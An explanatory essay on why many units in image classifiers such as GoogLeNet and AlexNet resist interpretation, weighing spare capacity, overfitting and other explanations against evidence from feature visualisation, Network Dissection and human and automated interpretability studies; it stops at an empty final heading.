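# Why many intermediate units in image classifiers resist interpretation, and whether spare capacity or overfitting explains it

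## Units, visualisations and the two explanations at issue

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". It computes these scores through intermediate layers, each made up of many small computing elements called units. Researchers try to work out what individual units respond to. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's head or a wheel. Many others show no such pattern, and researchers disagree about why.

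One explanation is that the network has more units than its task needs, so the surplus units have no definite function. Another is that training has fitted some units to chance details of the training images, which mean nothing to a human observer and do not recur in new images. A rival account is that the network has too few units for everything it represents, so several unrelated things share one unit.

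Much of the evidence comes from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog.

### From picture to units

A convolutional classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first layer slides a small window of weights across the grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers in the window by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. The result is a new grid, or channel, whose values show where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. A layer has tens or hundreds of channels, each with its own weights. The next layer does the same to these channels instead of to the colours, so that the activity of channel k at position (x, y) is

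a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k,i(u, v) · a_i(x + u, y + v))

The sum runs over every channel i of the layer below and every offset (u, v) within the window. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Pooling steps between some layers shrink the grid, so later channels draw on larger patches of the picture. Layer 5a, near the end of GoogLeNet, receives 832 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or 40,768 numbers (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*). A fully connected layer, in which every neuron draws on the whole layer below, then produces the class scores.

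A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so one description should fit all of its positions. But training only adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. It does not assign a function to any unit, so it is not obvious that a single unit should have a function that can be described.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tests this with Network Dissection, a method that labels a unit by how much the regions where it is active overlap with concepts that people have marked in images. Rotating a layer's activity, so that each new axis blends many units, does not change the network's output if the rotation is undone before the next layer. Yet the rotated axes matched human concepts significantly less often than the original units did. Single units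 are therefore a reasonable place to look for such concepts, even if they are not the only one.

Interpreting a unit means finding a short description that predicts how it will respond to new images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives unusually full evidence for the curve detectors in an early GoogLeNet layer. Images synthesised to excite these units contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. The units responded to artificial curves only near the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated a photograph, the response shifted from one unit to the unit for the next orientation. The researchers also worked out from the incoming weights how the units detect curves, and checked that later units for circles and spirals use the detectors' output. Finally, they used the same method to write a set of weights by hand, and the resulting units behaved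 much like the originals. Researchers judge most other units only from synthesised images and the photographs that excite them most.

### How feature visualisation works

Feature visualisation produces the synthesised images. It relies on the fact that one can calculate, for any picture, how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a unit's activity. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give a procedure for GoogLeNet:

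1. Choose a target. For a unit this is the activity of its channel over all positions, though a single position, a whole layer or a class score will also serve.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Calculate the gradient of the target with respect to the image, and change the image slightly in the direction that raises the target.
4. Repeat. They took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimisation rule, at a learning rate of 0.05.

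Without further constraints, these steps produce a picture full of fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognisable. The noise seems to be closely related to adversarial examples, images that exploit a network's quirks to produce a wrong response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not claim to understand it fully, but they trace part of it to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

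The remedy is regularisation, meaning any constraint that steers the search towards more natural images. A frequency penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but it also discourages real edges. Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A learned prior limits the search to images that a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, can make. The results look photographic, but it is hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the second network.

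To reduce noise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mainly on random transformations. They shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They reduced the noise further by describing the image by its component waves instead of its pixels and by statistically separating the colour channels. They could not say for sure whether this change of coordinates only speeds up the search or leads it to different images. Because all these choices affect the picture, a strange visualisation alone does not prove that the unit is unusual.

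Dataset examples are the simpler alternative. The researcher runs a large set of real photographs through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most. These contain no artefacts of optimisation, and the researcher can also inspect photographs that activate the unit only moderately. However, things occur together in photographs, so if a unit's strongest examples all show boats, it might respond to hulls or to water. Optimisation can separate the two because it adds to the image whatever raises the unit's activity, but it usually yields one extreme image, which may show only one facet of what the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised several images at once and penalised them for resembling one another, though this penalty can introduce irrelevant details such as eyes.

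### A clear unit and an unclear one

Unit 143 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a shows how the two methods work together. A single visualisation suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert asked for several different images, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Unit 143 counts as clear because this description explains even its response to the spoon. A clear unit may still respond to things that look quite different from one another. Unit 9 of layer mixed5a, for example, responds to many sorts of ball.

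The visualisations of unit 55 in layer mixed4e, by contrast, show cats, foxes and cars. When Olah and colleagues returned to the unit in 2020, they listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The two lists differ slightly, which suggests that such descriptions are loose even for a well-studied unit. The group considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the visualisations contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

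According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which shows every channel from layers 3a to 5b, the early layers contain mostly textures, and layers 4a to 4c contain many recognisable objects and object parts. Units that react to several unrelated things start to appear in 4d, and by 5b the visualisations are "mostly nonsensical collages".

### Four kinds of unclear unit

A unit is unclear if neither visualisation nor dataset examples suggest a single description that predicts its response. At least four different conditions fit this definition.

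*Mixed* units, like unit 55, respond to a few recognisable but unrelated things. Black and colleagues give another example from layer 5a, a unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. Such units are usually called polysemantic, and they make it hard to trace a computation through the network. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

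Even a list of meanings cannot describe a *patternless* unit. DeepMind (2018) compared a unit that is active only for cats with a "confusing" one that is active or inactive for a seemingly random assortment of burgers, giraffes, houses and planes. In practice, mixed and patternless units are hard to tell apart, because a unit with a dozen meanings will look random if we see only a handful of dataset examples.

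*Silent* units barely activate on any real image, so they have no useful dataset examples. Optimisation may still find an image that activates them, but that image reveals little about how the network processes photographs.

Some units are *part-way towards a concept*. They respond to something close to a human category without matching it. For example, a unit might respond to most wheels but also to plates and clock faces.

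Any of these verdicts can be premature. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by a family of units that turned out to have a simple description nobody had thought to look for. The units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background.

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to several unrelated variables, and contrasts it with a "pure" one. Neuroscientists call this behaviour mixed selectivity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the terminology, traces the observation to neuroscience in the 1960s and, for artificial networks, to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. Black and colleagues suggest that a 2016 paper by Nguyen and others and the 2017 work on unit 55 were perhaps the first to identify such units explicitly in image classifiers.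 The word "polysemantic" describes the observation without specifying its cause. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions.

### Who has proposed what

Overcapacity means having more units or weights than the task requires. Overfitting means fitting details of the training images that do not carry over to new ones, which produces a gap between training and test accuracy. A network can have either without the other. A very wide network may classify new images as well as a narrow one, and a network with no spare units may still overfit if it is trained on too few images.

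The parts of the overcapacity explanation come from different places, and nobody seems to have proposed the whole claim as a theory of unclear units. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) come nearest in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*. They compared networks with 20 and with 2,048 units in the last layer before the class scores, both 99.0 per cent accurate on test images of handwritten digits, and found the individual units of the wide network harder to interpret. They suggested that each unit carries a smaller share of the information as the number of units grows. This does not quite fit the idea that the extra units are idle, because the information in the wide layer was spread across all its units, and combinations of units remained interpretable.

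A mechanism for idle surplus appears in Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*. They distinguish prunable units, which one can remove with little change to the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of the activity of others in the layer. Take a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activity **u** and whose output is **θ**·**u**, where **θ** holds the output weights. There are several ways to double the layer without changing the output:

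- Copy the layer, giving [**u**, **u**], and set the output weights to [**θ**, 0]. The copies are both redundant and prunable.
- Add units **v** whose activity is unrelated to **u**, and again use the weights [**θ**, 0]. The new units are prunable but not redundant.
- Copy the layer and use the weights ½[**θ** + b, **θ** − b] with a large constant b. The b terms cancel, so half the units are redundant, but removing any one of them upsets the balance and changes the output a great deal.

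The overcapacity explanation relies on the units **v**, which could respond to anything because the output does not depend on them. But a surplus unit can also be easy to interpret, as a copy of a clear dog detector would be. Casper and colleagues do not claim that surplus units are hard to interpret, so the overcapacity explanation needs separate evidence for that claim.

Chris Olah tentatively supports the overfitting explanation in a comment on the online post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. He lists overfitting among several reasons why some classifiers are harder to understand than others, and cites work in which it seemed to make features less interpretable. The closely related diversity hypothesis ties interpretable features to varied training data.

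An earlier view of Olah's suggests that overcapacity is not the explanation. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger 2019), Olah thinks very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat stronger ones are not, because they "don't have the capacity to express the full concepts that they need" and rely on confused concepts that only roughly match the real ones. Models that are stronger still have crisper concepts. Hubinger gives the example that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the 2012 classifier AlexNet. Hubinger warns that the wording is his interpretation, though Olah, replying under the post, called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. In the same thread, Daniel Filan objected that the evidence was weak because nobody had shown how the network constructs these apparently human-like concepts.

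Olah has since written that he drew the original graph for a talk in about 2017 and meant it only as a vague intuition. He still finds networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits very hard to understand, large convolutional ones perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet noticeably easier and InceptionV1 easier still. But he describes this trend as a qualitative, unsystematic observation and suspects that several causes are involved, including limited models, overfitting, superposition and the peculiarities of vision.

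### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen when researchers change a network or its training.

| Explanation | Wider network, same task | Deletion and pruning | Gap between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcapacity | More unclear units | Deleting unclear units costs little; pruned networks have fewer of them | No link expected |
| Overfitting | No change unless the gap changes | Deleting unclear units hurts accuracy on training images more than on new ones | Share of unclear units follows the gap |
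| Too few units | Fewer unclear units | Deleting a mixed unit harms several unrelated classes; pruning may force more sharing | No direct link |
| Half-formed concepts | Fewer, if width makes the network stronger | Deletion has a cost, since the network relies on its rough concepts | No direct link |

Varying a network's width best separates overcapacity from a shortage of units, because the two predict opposite results. A shortage explains mixed units but doesn't explain silent ones, while a surplus most naturally produces silent or patternless units. A simple count of unclear units could therefore mislead, since widening a network might reduce the number of mixed units, increase the number of silent or patternless ones, and leave the total unchanged.

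Deleting unclear units is only a partial test of the overcapacity explanation. They were not surplus if removing them does serious damage. If it does little, they may have been surplus, but many clear units may be too. The explanation holds only if unclear units are more dispensable than clear ones.

Overfitting and a shortage of units can also work together. Olah notes that a feature fitted to a few training images is active very rarely, and that rarely active features are the easiest to combine in a single unit. An overfitted network could then have many mixed units because it has to represent these fitted details along with everything else. The share of unclear units would then rise with the gap between training and test accuracy, as expected under the overfitting explanation, but the immediate cause would be a shortage of units.

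## How many units in trained networks make no sense

In surveys of trained image classifiers, the share of a layer's units left unexplained ranges from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths, mostly because the surveys use different criteria for explaining a unit. Describing the few images that activate a unit most is much easier than showing that the unit reliably detects one kind of thing.

### A catalogue of the early layers

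The first five layers of GoogLeNet contain 1,056 units. One group of researchers sorted them by hand into families, such as detectors of lines, curves or fur. They looked at each unit's visualisation and dataset examples, and at the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. They wrote whole articles about a few units but spent only a few minutes on many others. They call the families ad hoc and have little confidence in some of them. A unit could be placed in a family because somebody recognised roughly what it responds to, without that description having been tested.

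Most units in GoogLeNet's first layer respond either to edges at a particular angle or to a contrast between two colours. The researchers had found the same in every other vision model they examined, but GoogLeNet's units are messier than usual. They suspect that the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, because the network predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train. If so, some of the messiness comes from incomplete training rather than from spare capacity or overfitting.

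Units become harder to describe in the fifth layer, mixed3b, which holds 480 of the 1,056 units. Some detect object boundaries or very small heads, and others still detect simple colour patterns. But many can't be described simply in terms of lines and colours and are not yet specific to any object. Some, for example, seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

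These units are an intermediate step towards a concept, in a computation that later layers continue. That could explain their vagueness without spare capacity or overfitting. The catalogue cannot rule out spare capacity, though, because the researchers assume that training creates a feature only if later layers can use it. Anyone who thinks some units are surplus would dispute that assumption.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

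Sorting units by eye is slow, and the results are hard to compare between networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job for convolutional layers. They assembled a set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. The method then scores unit k against concept c as follows:

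1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold T_k that the unit's activity exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activity to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the activity reaches T_k. This marked area is M_k.
3. Compare M_k with L_c, the area that people labelled as the concept, by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover:

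IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

4. Find the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, give the unit that concept as its label.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The sums run over all images with at least one label of the same category as c, such as "object".

Suppose a unit's marked area covers 1,000,000 pixels, people have labelled 600,000 pixels as "bus", and 200,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000,000 + 600,000 − 200,000 = 1,400,000 pixels, so the score is 200,000 / 1,400,000, or about 0.14, and the unit counts as a bus detector. It would still count if the two areas shared only 62,000 pixels, which gives a score just above 0.04, even though about 94 per cent of the area where the unit is most active would then contain no bus.

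Such a low bar is partly justified because the marked areas are small by design, so even a perfectly specific unit can get a low score. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the pixels and the unit marks 0.5 per cent, all inside the concept, the score is only 0.1. The best bus and aeroplane detectors in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* score above 0.25.

A labelled unit may still respond to more than one concept. Because the method keeps only the best label, a unit that responds to both cats and cars counts as a cat detector if its overlap with cats is large enough. In GoogLeNet, one labelled unit responds to horses and dogs, and another responds to jets and white ellipsoids.

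A unit without a label may still be clear. The set of concepts has no entry for the corner of a room, and a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to get that label. These gaps affect early layers most. Researchers who catalogued GoogLeNet found that the method weakly matched many apparent curve and boundary detectors in mixed3b to objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. It matched one unit most closely to cats, though the unit appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

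The share of labelled units also depends on the thresholds researchers choose. With a looser activation threshold, a unit sensitive to paintings and a unit sensitive to horses both matched the colour brown best. Changing the 0.04 cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but the networks rank in much the same order.

### What people made of AlexNet's units

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgement, using a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In earlier work, people had written a short description of each unit after seeing the image regions that activated it most. New raters then judged whether each description was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if its description passed. Further raters judged both the human descriptions and the automatic labels of these units.

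| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Left unexplained | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 41% | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 51% | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 36% | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 33% | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 24% | 91% | 71% |

Of the 1,376 units, 882 passed, which leaves 36 per cent unexplained. The unexplained share is highest in the second layer and lowest in the last, where most interpretable units respond to objects. Some of this trend may reflect the raters more than the network, since people find it easier to name an object than a texture. The criterion is also lenient, because the raters saw only the images that activated each unit most.

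*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* compares architectures by counting the different concepts that units in the last convolutional layer match. ResNet comes first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The paper acknowledges that this count favours networks with large layers, and dividing it by the number of units puts VGG first. Neither figure gives the share of units with a label, because ten units that all detect dogs add only one concept to the count. The rankings therefore do not show which architecture has the fewest unclear units.

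### False alarms in supposed object detectors

A description that fits the images a unit responds to most strongly may fail for all the others. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this on a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They recorded how 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers responded to each of the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

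Of the 60 photographs that activated one of these units most, 59 showed a monarch butterfly, which made the unit look like a monarch detector. But those 59 were only about 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the set. The rest were spread over the unit's whole range of activity, and 72 did not activate it at all. Gale and colleagues then lowered the activation threshold to the point that best balanced including monarchs against excluding other images. More than 99 per cent of the photographs above this threshold showed something else.

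That figure exaggerates the problem, because monarch butterflies make up only about one in 580 of the photographs. A threshold that wrongly admitted 10 per cent of the other images would let in about 72,000 of them, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies. With so few butterflies, almost any unit would have a high proportion of false alarms. A second measure avoids this distortion by calculating the proportion of a class's images that excite a unit more than any image from another class does. This proportion never exceeded 8 per cent for any unit.

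Gale and colleagues also examined the 25 units in one layer of GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, with overlap scores from 0.04 to 0.11. They showed the network 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses, and looked at the 100 that activated each unit most strongly. For the unit with the highest overlap score, none of the 100 showed a bus. The best unit, with an overlap score of 0.08, had 58 bus photographs in its top 100. Each of the 25 units responded more strongly, on average, to buses than to other things, so the label is partly right, but it does not predict which images activate these units most.

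In a separate test, Gale and colleagues showed people panels of synthesised images and asked whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of participants said yes for only 4.3 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1 per cent in the first fully connected layer. The figure of more than nine-tenths unexplained comes from this test, but the criterion is very strict. Participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a clear texture detector would fail.

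Every unit in the output layer stands for a known class, yet only 59.3 per cent of them passed, so the test misses many units that it should detect. If it missed hidden units at the same rate, still only about 7 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer would stand for whole objects, so such units seem to be rare in AlexNet.

The other units may still have a meaning, because false alarms show only that a particular label is wrong. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other classes. If that feature were, say, a pattern of orange and black, the unit would make sense under that description.

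### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A more direct test of whether people understand a unit is to ask them to predict its response, without naming anything. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units in nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited the unit more. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

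The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million captioned images from the web. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets gave clearer units. When the reference images were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

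An average of 80 per cent is equivalent to knowing the answer in 60 per cent of trials and guessing in the rest. Even this overstates how well participants understood the units, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply, showing that participants could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly but understood its ordinary behaviour much less well. Units that were easy in the first test were not always easy in the second.

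How easily units could be interpreted varied far more within a network than between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a simple property that would predict which units were clear. They found that neither how tightly a unit's activity clusters in one part of the image nor how rarely the unit is active was reliably related to the scores. Rarely active units in this sample were no more or less likely to make sense, which doesn't support the idea that units with rare, specific triggers might be the ones that resist interpretation.

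### Automating the test for 835 networks

Testing every unit this way would be far too expensive, since GoogLeNet alone would cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs that excite the unit strongly and weakly, and E⁺ and E⁻ the matching sets of reference images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

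p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant α controls the program's confidence, and the researchers set it using a small part of the human data. When the photographs fit both sets equally well, p is 0.5. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers would set for even a perfect measure. The researchers also used the program to pick 42 units that should be very easy and 42 that should be very hard in each of two networks, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

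Zimmermann and colleagues scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average for each network lay between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The clearest units scored about equally well in every network, so the difference between networks came mainly from their least clear units. In the networks whose scores varied most, the scores formed two groups. One group resembled the scores of other networks, while the other lay only slightly above 0.5, where the reference images give almost no help.

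The overcapacity explanation predicts a normal population of units plus a batch of patternless ones, and this second group seems to match. But the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the patternless units are surplus, because the network may use them for something that people and the program fail to recognise.

Silent units are a more direct sign of spare capacity, but they are uncommon. The researchers set aside every unit whose activity stayed practically constant over the whole ImageNet training set. Of the 835 networks, 256 had no such units, 89 had more than 1 per cent, and 22 had more than 5 per cent. So if most networks have many surplus units, the activity of those units usually varies from image to image.

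The survey also reveals three broad patterns:

- *Accuracy.* Networks that classify ImageNet better tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine networks in the human study showed no such relation when the reference images were photographs. In the larger sample it was visible, and scores also fell as a single network gained accuracy in training.
- *Depth.* Scores start high, drop in the first fifth of a network, rise steadily through most of the rest and drop again in the last tenth.
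- *Width.* Layers that are wide compared with others in the same network tend to have higher scores. The relation is stronger for convolutional and linear layers than for layers that apply batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training.

The pattern for accuracy fits poorly with two of the explanations, overfitting and half-formed concepts. If either were the main cause, one might expect the networks that do best on new images to have the clearest units. However, an accurate network can still have a wide gap between its training and test accuracy. Olah's observation that GoogLeNet is clearer than AlexNet may also be correct without applying to the more accurate networks that followed.

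The pattern for depth seems to contradict the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, where the last layers of GoogLeNet contain mostly nonsensical collages. This may be partly because the test does not require a unit to have a single meaning. If a unit responds to cats and cars, its reference images will show both, so people can match a new photograph of a cat to them, and the unit may score well despite being mixed. The survey also leaves out silent units, so its scores are mainly a measure of patternless ones.

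### Why published networks cannot isolate capacity

ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, but its units are no clearer. This comparison doesn't test capacity alone, because the two networks also differ in architecture and training procedure, and any of these differences could affect how clear the units are. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives an example where size played no part. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of concepts the network matched, although its accuracy hardly changed.

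Several effects may also cancel out. Suppose extra units make a network harder to interpret and extra training images make it easier. Developers usually increase both together, so a comparison of published networks could show no change even if each effect were large. The fall in scores as accuracy rises has the same problem, because more accurate networks are often larger, newer and trained on more data.

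The size of a network does not show how much spare capacity it has, because that also depends on the task. A network trained on 400 million varied images has more to represent than one trained only on ImageNet, so it may be short of units even if it is larger. Counting weights can also mislead, because adding layers gives a network more weights without giving any single layer more units.

Comparing layers within one network keeps the training data and procedure the same, but not the depth. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so wide layers may score higher because they are deeper. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result only as a hint that width helps. Their correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers also comes from five averages, which hide most of the variation between layers. If width does help, a shortage of units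 is a more likely explanation for the uninterpretable ones than a surplus.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in the human study, which included ResNet-50 and a version of it with wider layers. Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from the added width. However, they tested only 84 units in each network and designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller effect in either direction. All the networks in these surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for newer vision models.

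## Whether the visualisation method is at fault

Some units may be interpretable but seem not to be because researchers examine them with poor tools. Feature visualisation is an obvious candidate, since its images depend on many choices that have nothing to do with the unit. Fixed lists of concepts and small sets of dataset examples can also hide what a unit does. If better tools let researchers interpret most of the units that now seem unclear, spare capacity and overfitting would have little left to explain.

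### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared feature visualisations with real photographs as guides to what a unit in GoogLeNet responds to. Participants chose the photograph that excited the unit more, a task that Zimmermann and colleagues later applied to nine networks.

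Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than chance. If every wrong answer was a guess, they recognised the right photograph without guessing in 64 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs. So in about a fifth of trials, photographs let participants see a pattern that the visualisations did not. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 others found a wider gap, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs.

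The test may favour photographs, because participants can match one photograph to another by their general look. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers want to explain how units respond to real images, so real images make a fair test. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on units chosen for their interpretable visualisations than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

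The hardest units had varied reference images, or features that matched no human concept. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants answered correctly for these units. People can apparently recognise a pattern they can't put into words, so a unit without a good description may still behave predictably.

Photographs also helped more than synthetic visualisations in every network where the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two. Visualisations of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but still less useful than photographs. Researchers had tuned the visualisation procedure mainly on GoogLeNet, so it may work less well on other networks regardless of how interpretable their units are. Units that were easy to judge from photographs were not reliably easy to judge from visualisations.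 The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general trend.

### Which part of a photograph matters

Feature visualisation is also supposed to separate what causes a response from what merely appears alongside it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online.

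Researchers made two copies of each of several photographs that strongly excite a GoogLeNet unit, and covered part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

With feature visualisations as a guide, participants chose correctly in 67 per cent of trials according to the paper's results section, or 68 per cent according to its abstract. Accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60 per cent with none. Two simple rules that required no knowledge of the unit did almost as well, at 63 per cent each: choosing the copy in which the main object was easier to see, and choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, did only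 1 to 6 percentage points better than the recruits.

Neither photographs nor visualisations have an advantage in this test. The advantage photographs had in the earlier test may therefore have come partly from general resemblance. The lack of an advantage for visualisations counts against the claim that they isolate causes.

The low scores were partly due to the task. In some photographs the two squares had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A square of fixed size also cannot isolate a thin line or a texture that fills the picture. People still found a few units easy, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but they scored close to chance on most. Neither guide helped people much in working out what a typical unit depends on.

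### How a visualisation can mislead

A visualisation can also look perfectly clear and be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, then connected the three to a new unit A. With a large constant k, the circuit in effect computes

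B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A copies the doughnut unit. Visualising A therefore produces doughnuts, although A responds only to feathers in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer such a circuit, each one produced another unit's visualisation, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

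Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers gave a layer of ResNet-50 extra components that stay inactive on photographs and switch on only at these extreme levels. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a milder version of the problem occurs in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They visualised its output units, whose classes are known, fed the resulting images back into the network, and compared each layer's activity with its activity for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and two of different classes typically score 0.

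The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third, so a synthetic cat activates the cat unit by a largely different route from a photographed one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but this evidence covers only output units, whose visualisations depend on every layer of the network. For a unit in an early or middle layer, there are fewer layers in which the processing of an optimised image can differ from that of a photograph.

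They also prove a theorem about what one can learn from extremes alone. It treats a unit as a function f that assigns each possible image a number between 0 and 1. The user knows the images that give the highest and lowest values, along with those two values, and must predict f for any other image. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that no rule for using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f comes from a trained neural network. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves differently enough in between to make the rule fail. The user cannot even be sure whether a new image lies closer to the maximum or the minimum. Full guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a linear function of one input.

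This result concerns the worst case over all possible images, including ones that look like static. It assumes that the user has no dataset examples, has not looked at the weights and has seen only one image at each extreme. It therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show that visualisations usually mislead.

Visualisations may also make units look clearer than they are. An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers kept adjusting the procedure until the images made sense to people. Much of this work went into removing fine-grained noise, although nobody has conclusively shown that such patterns play no part in real photographs. The essay concludes that visualisations can suggest what a unit does but cannot confirm it, and Geirhos and colleagues give similar advice.

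### What the strongest responses leave out

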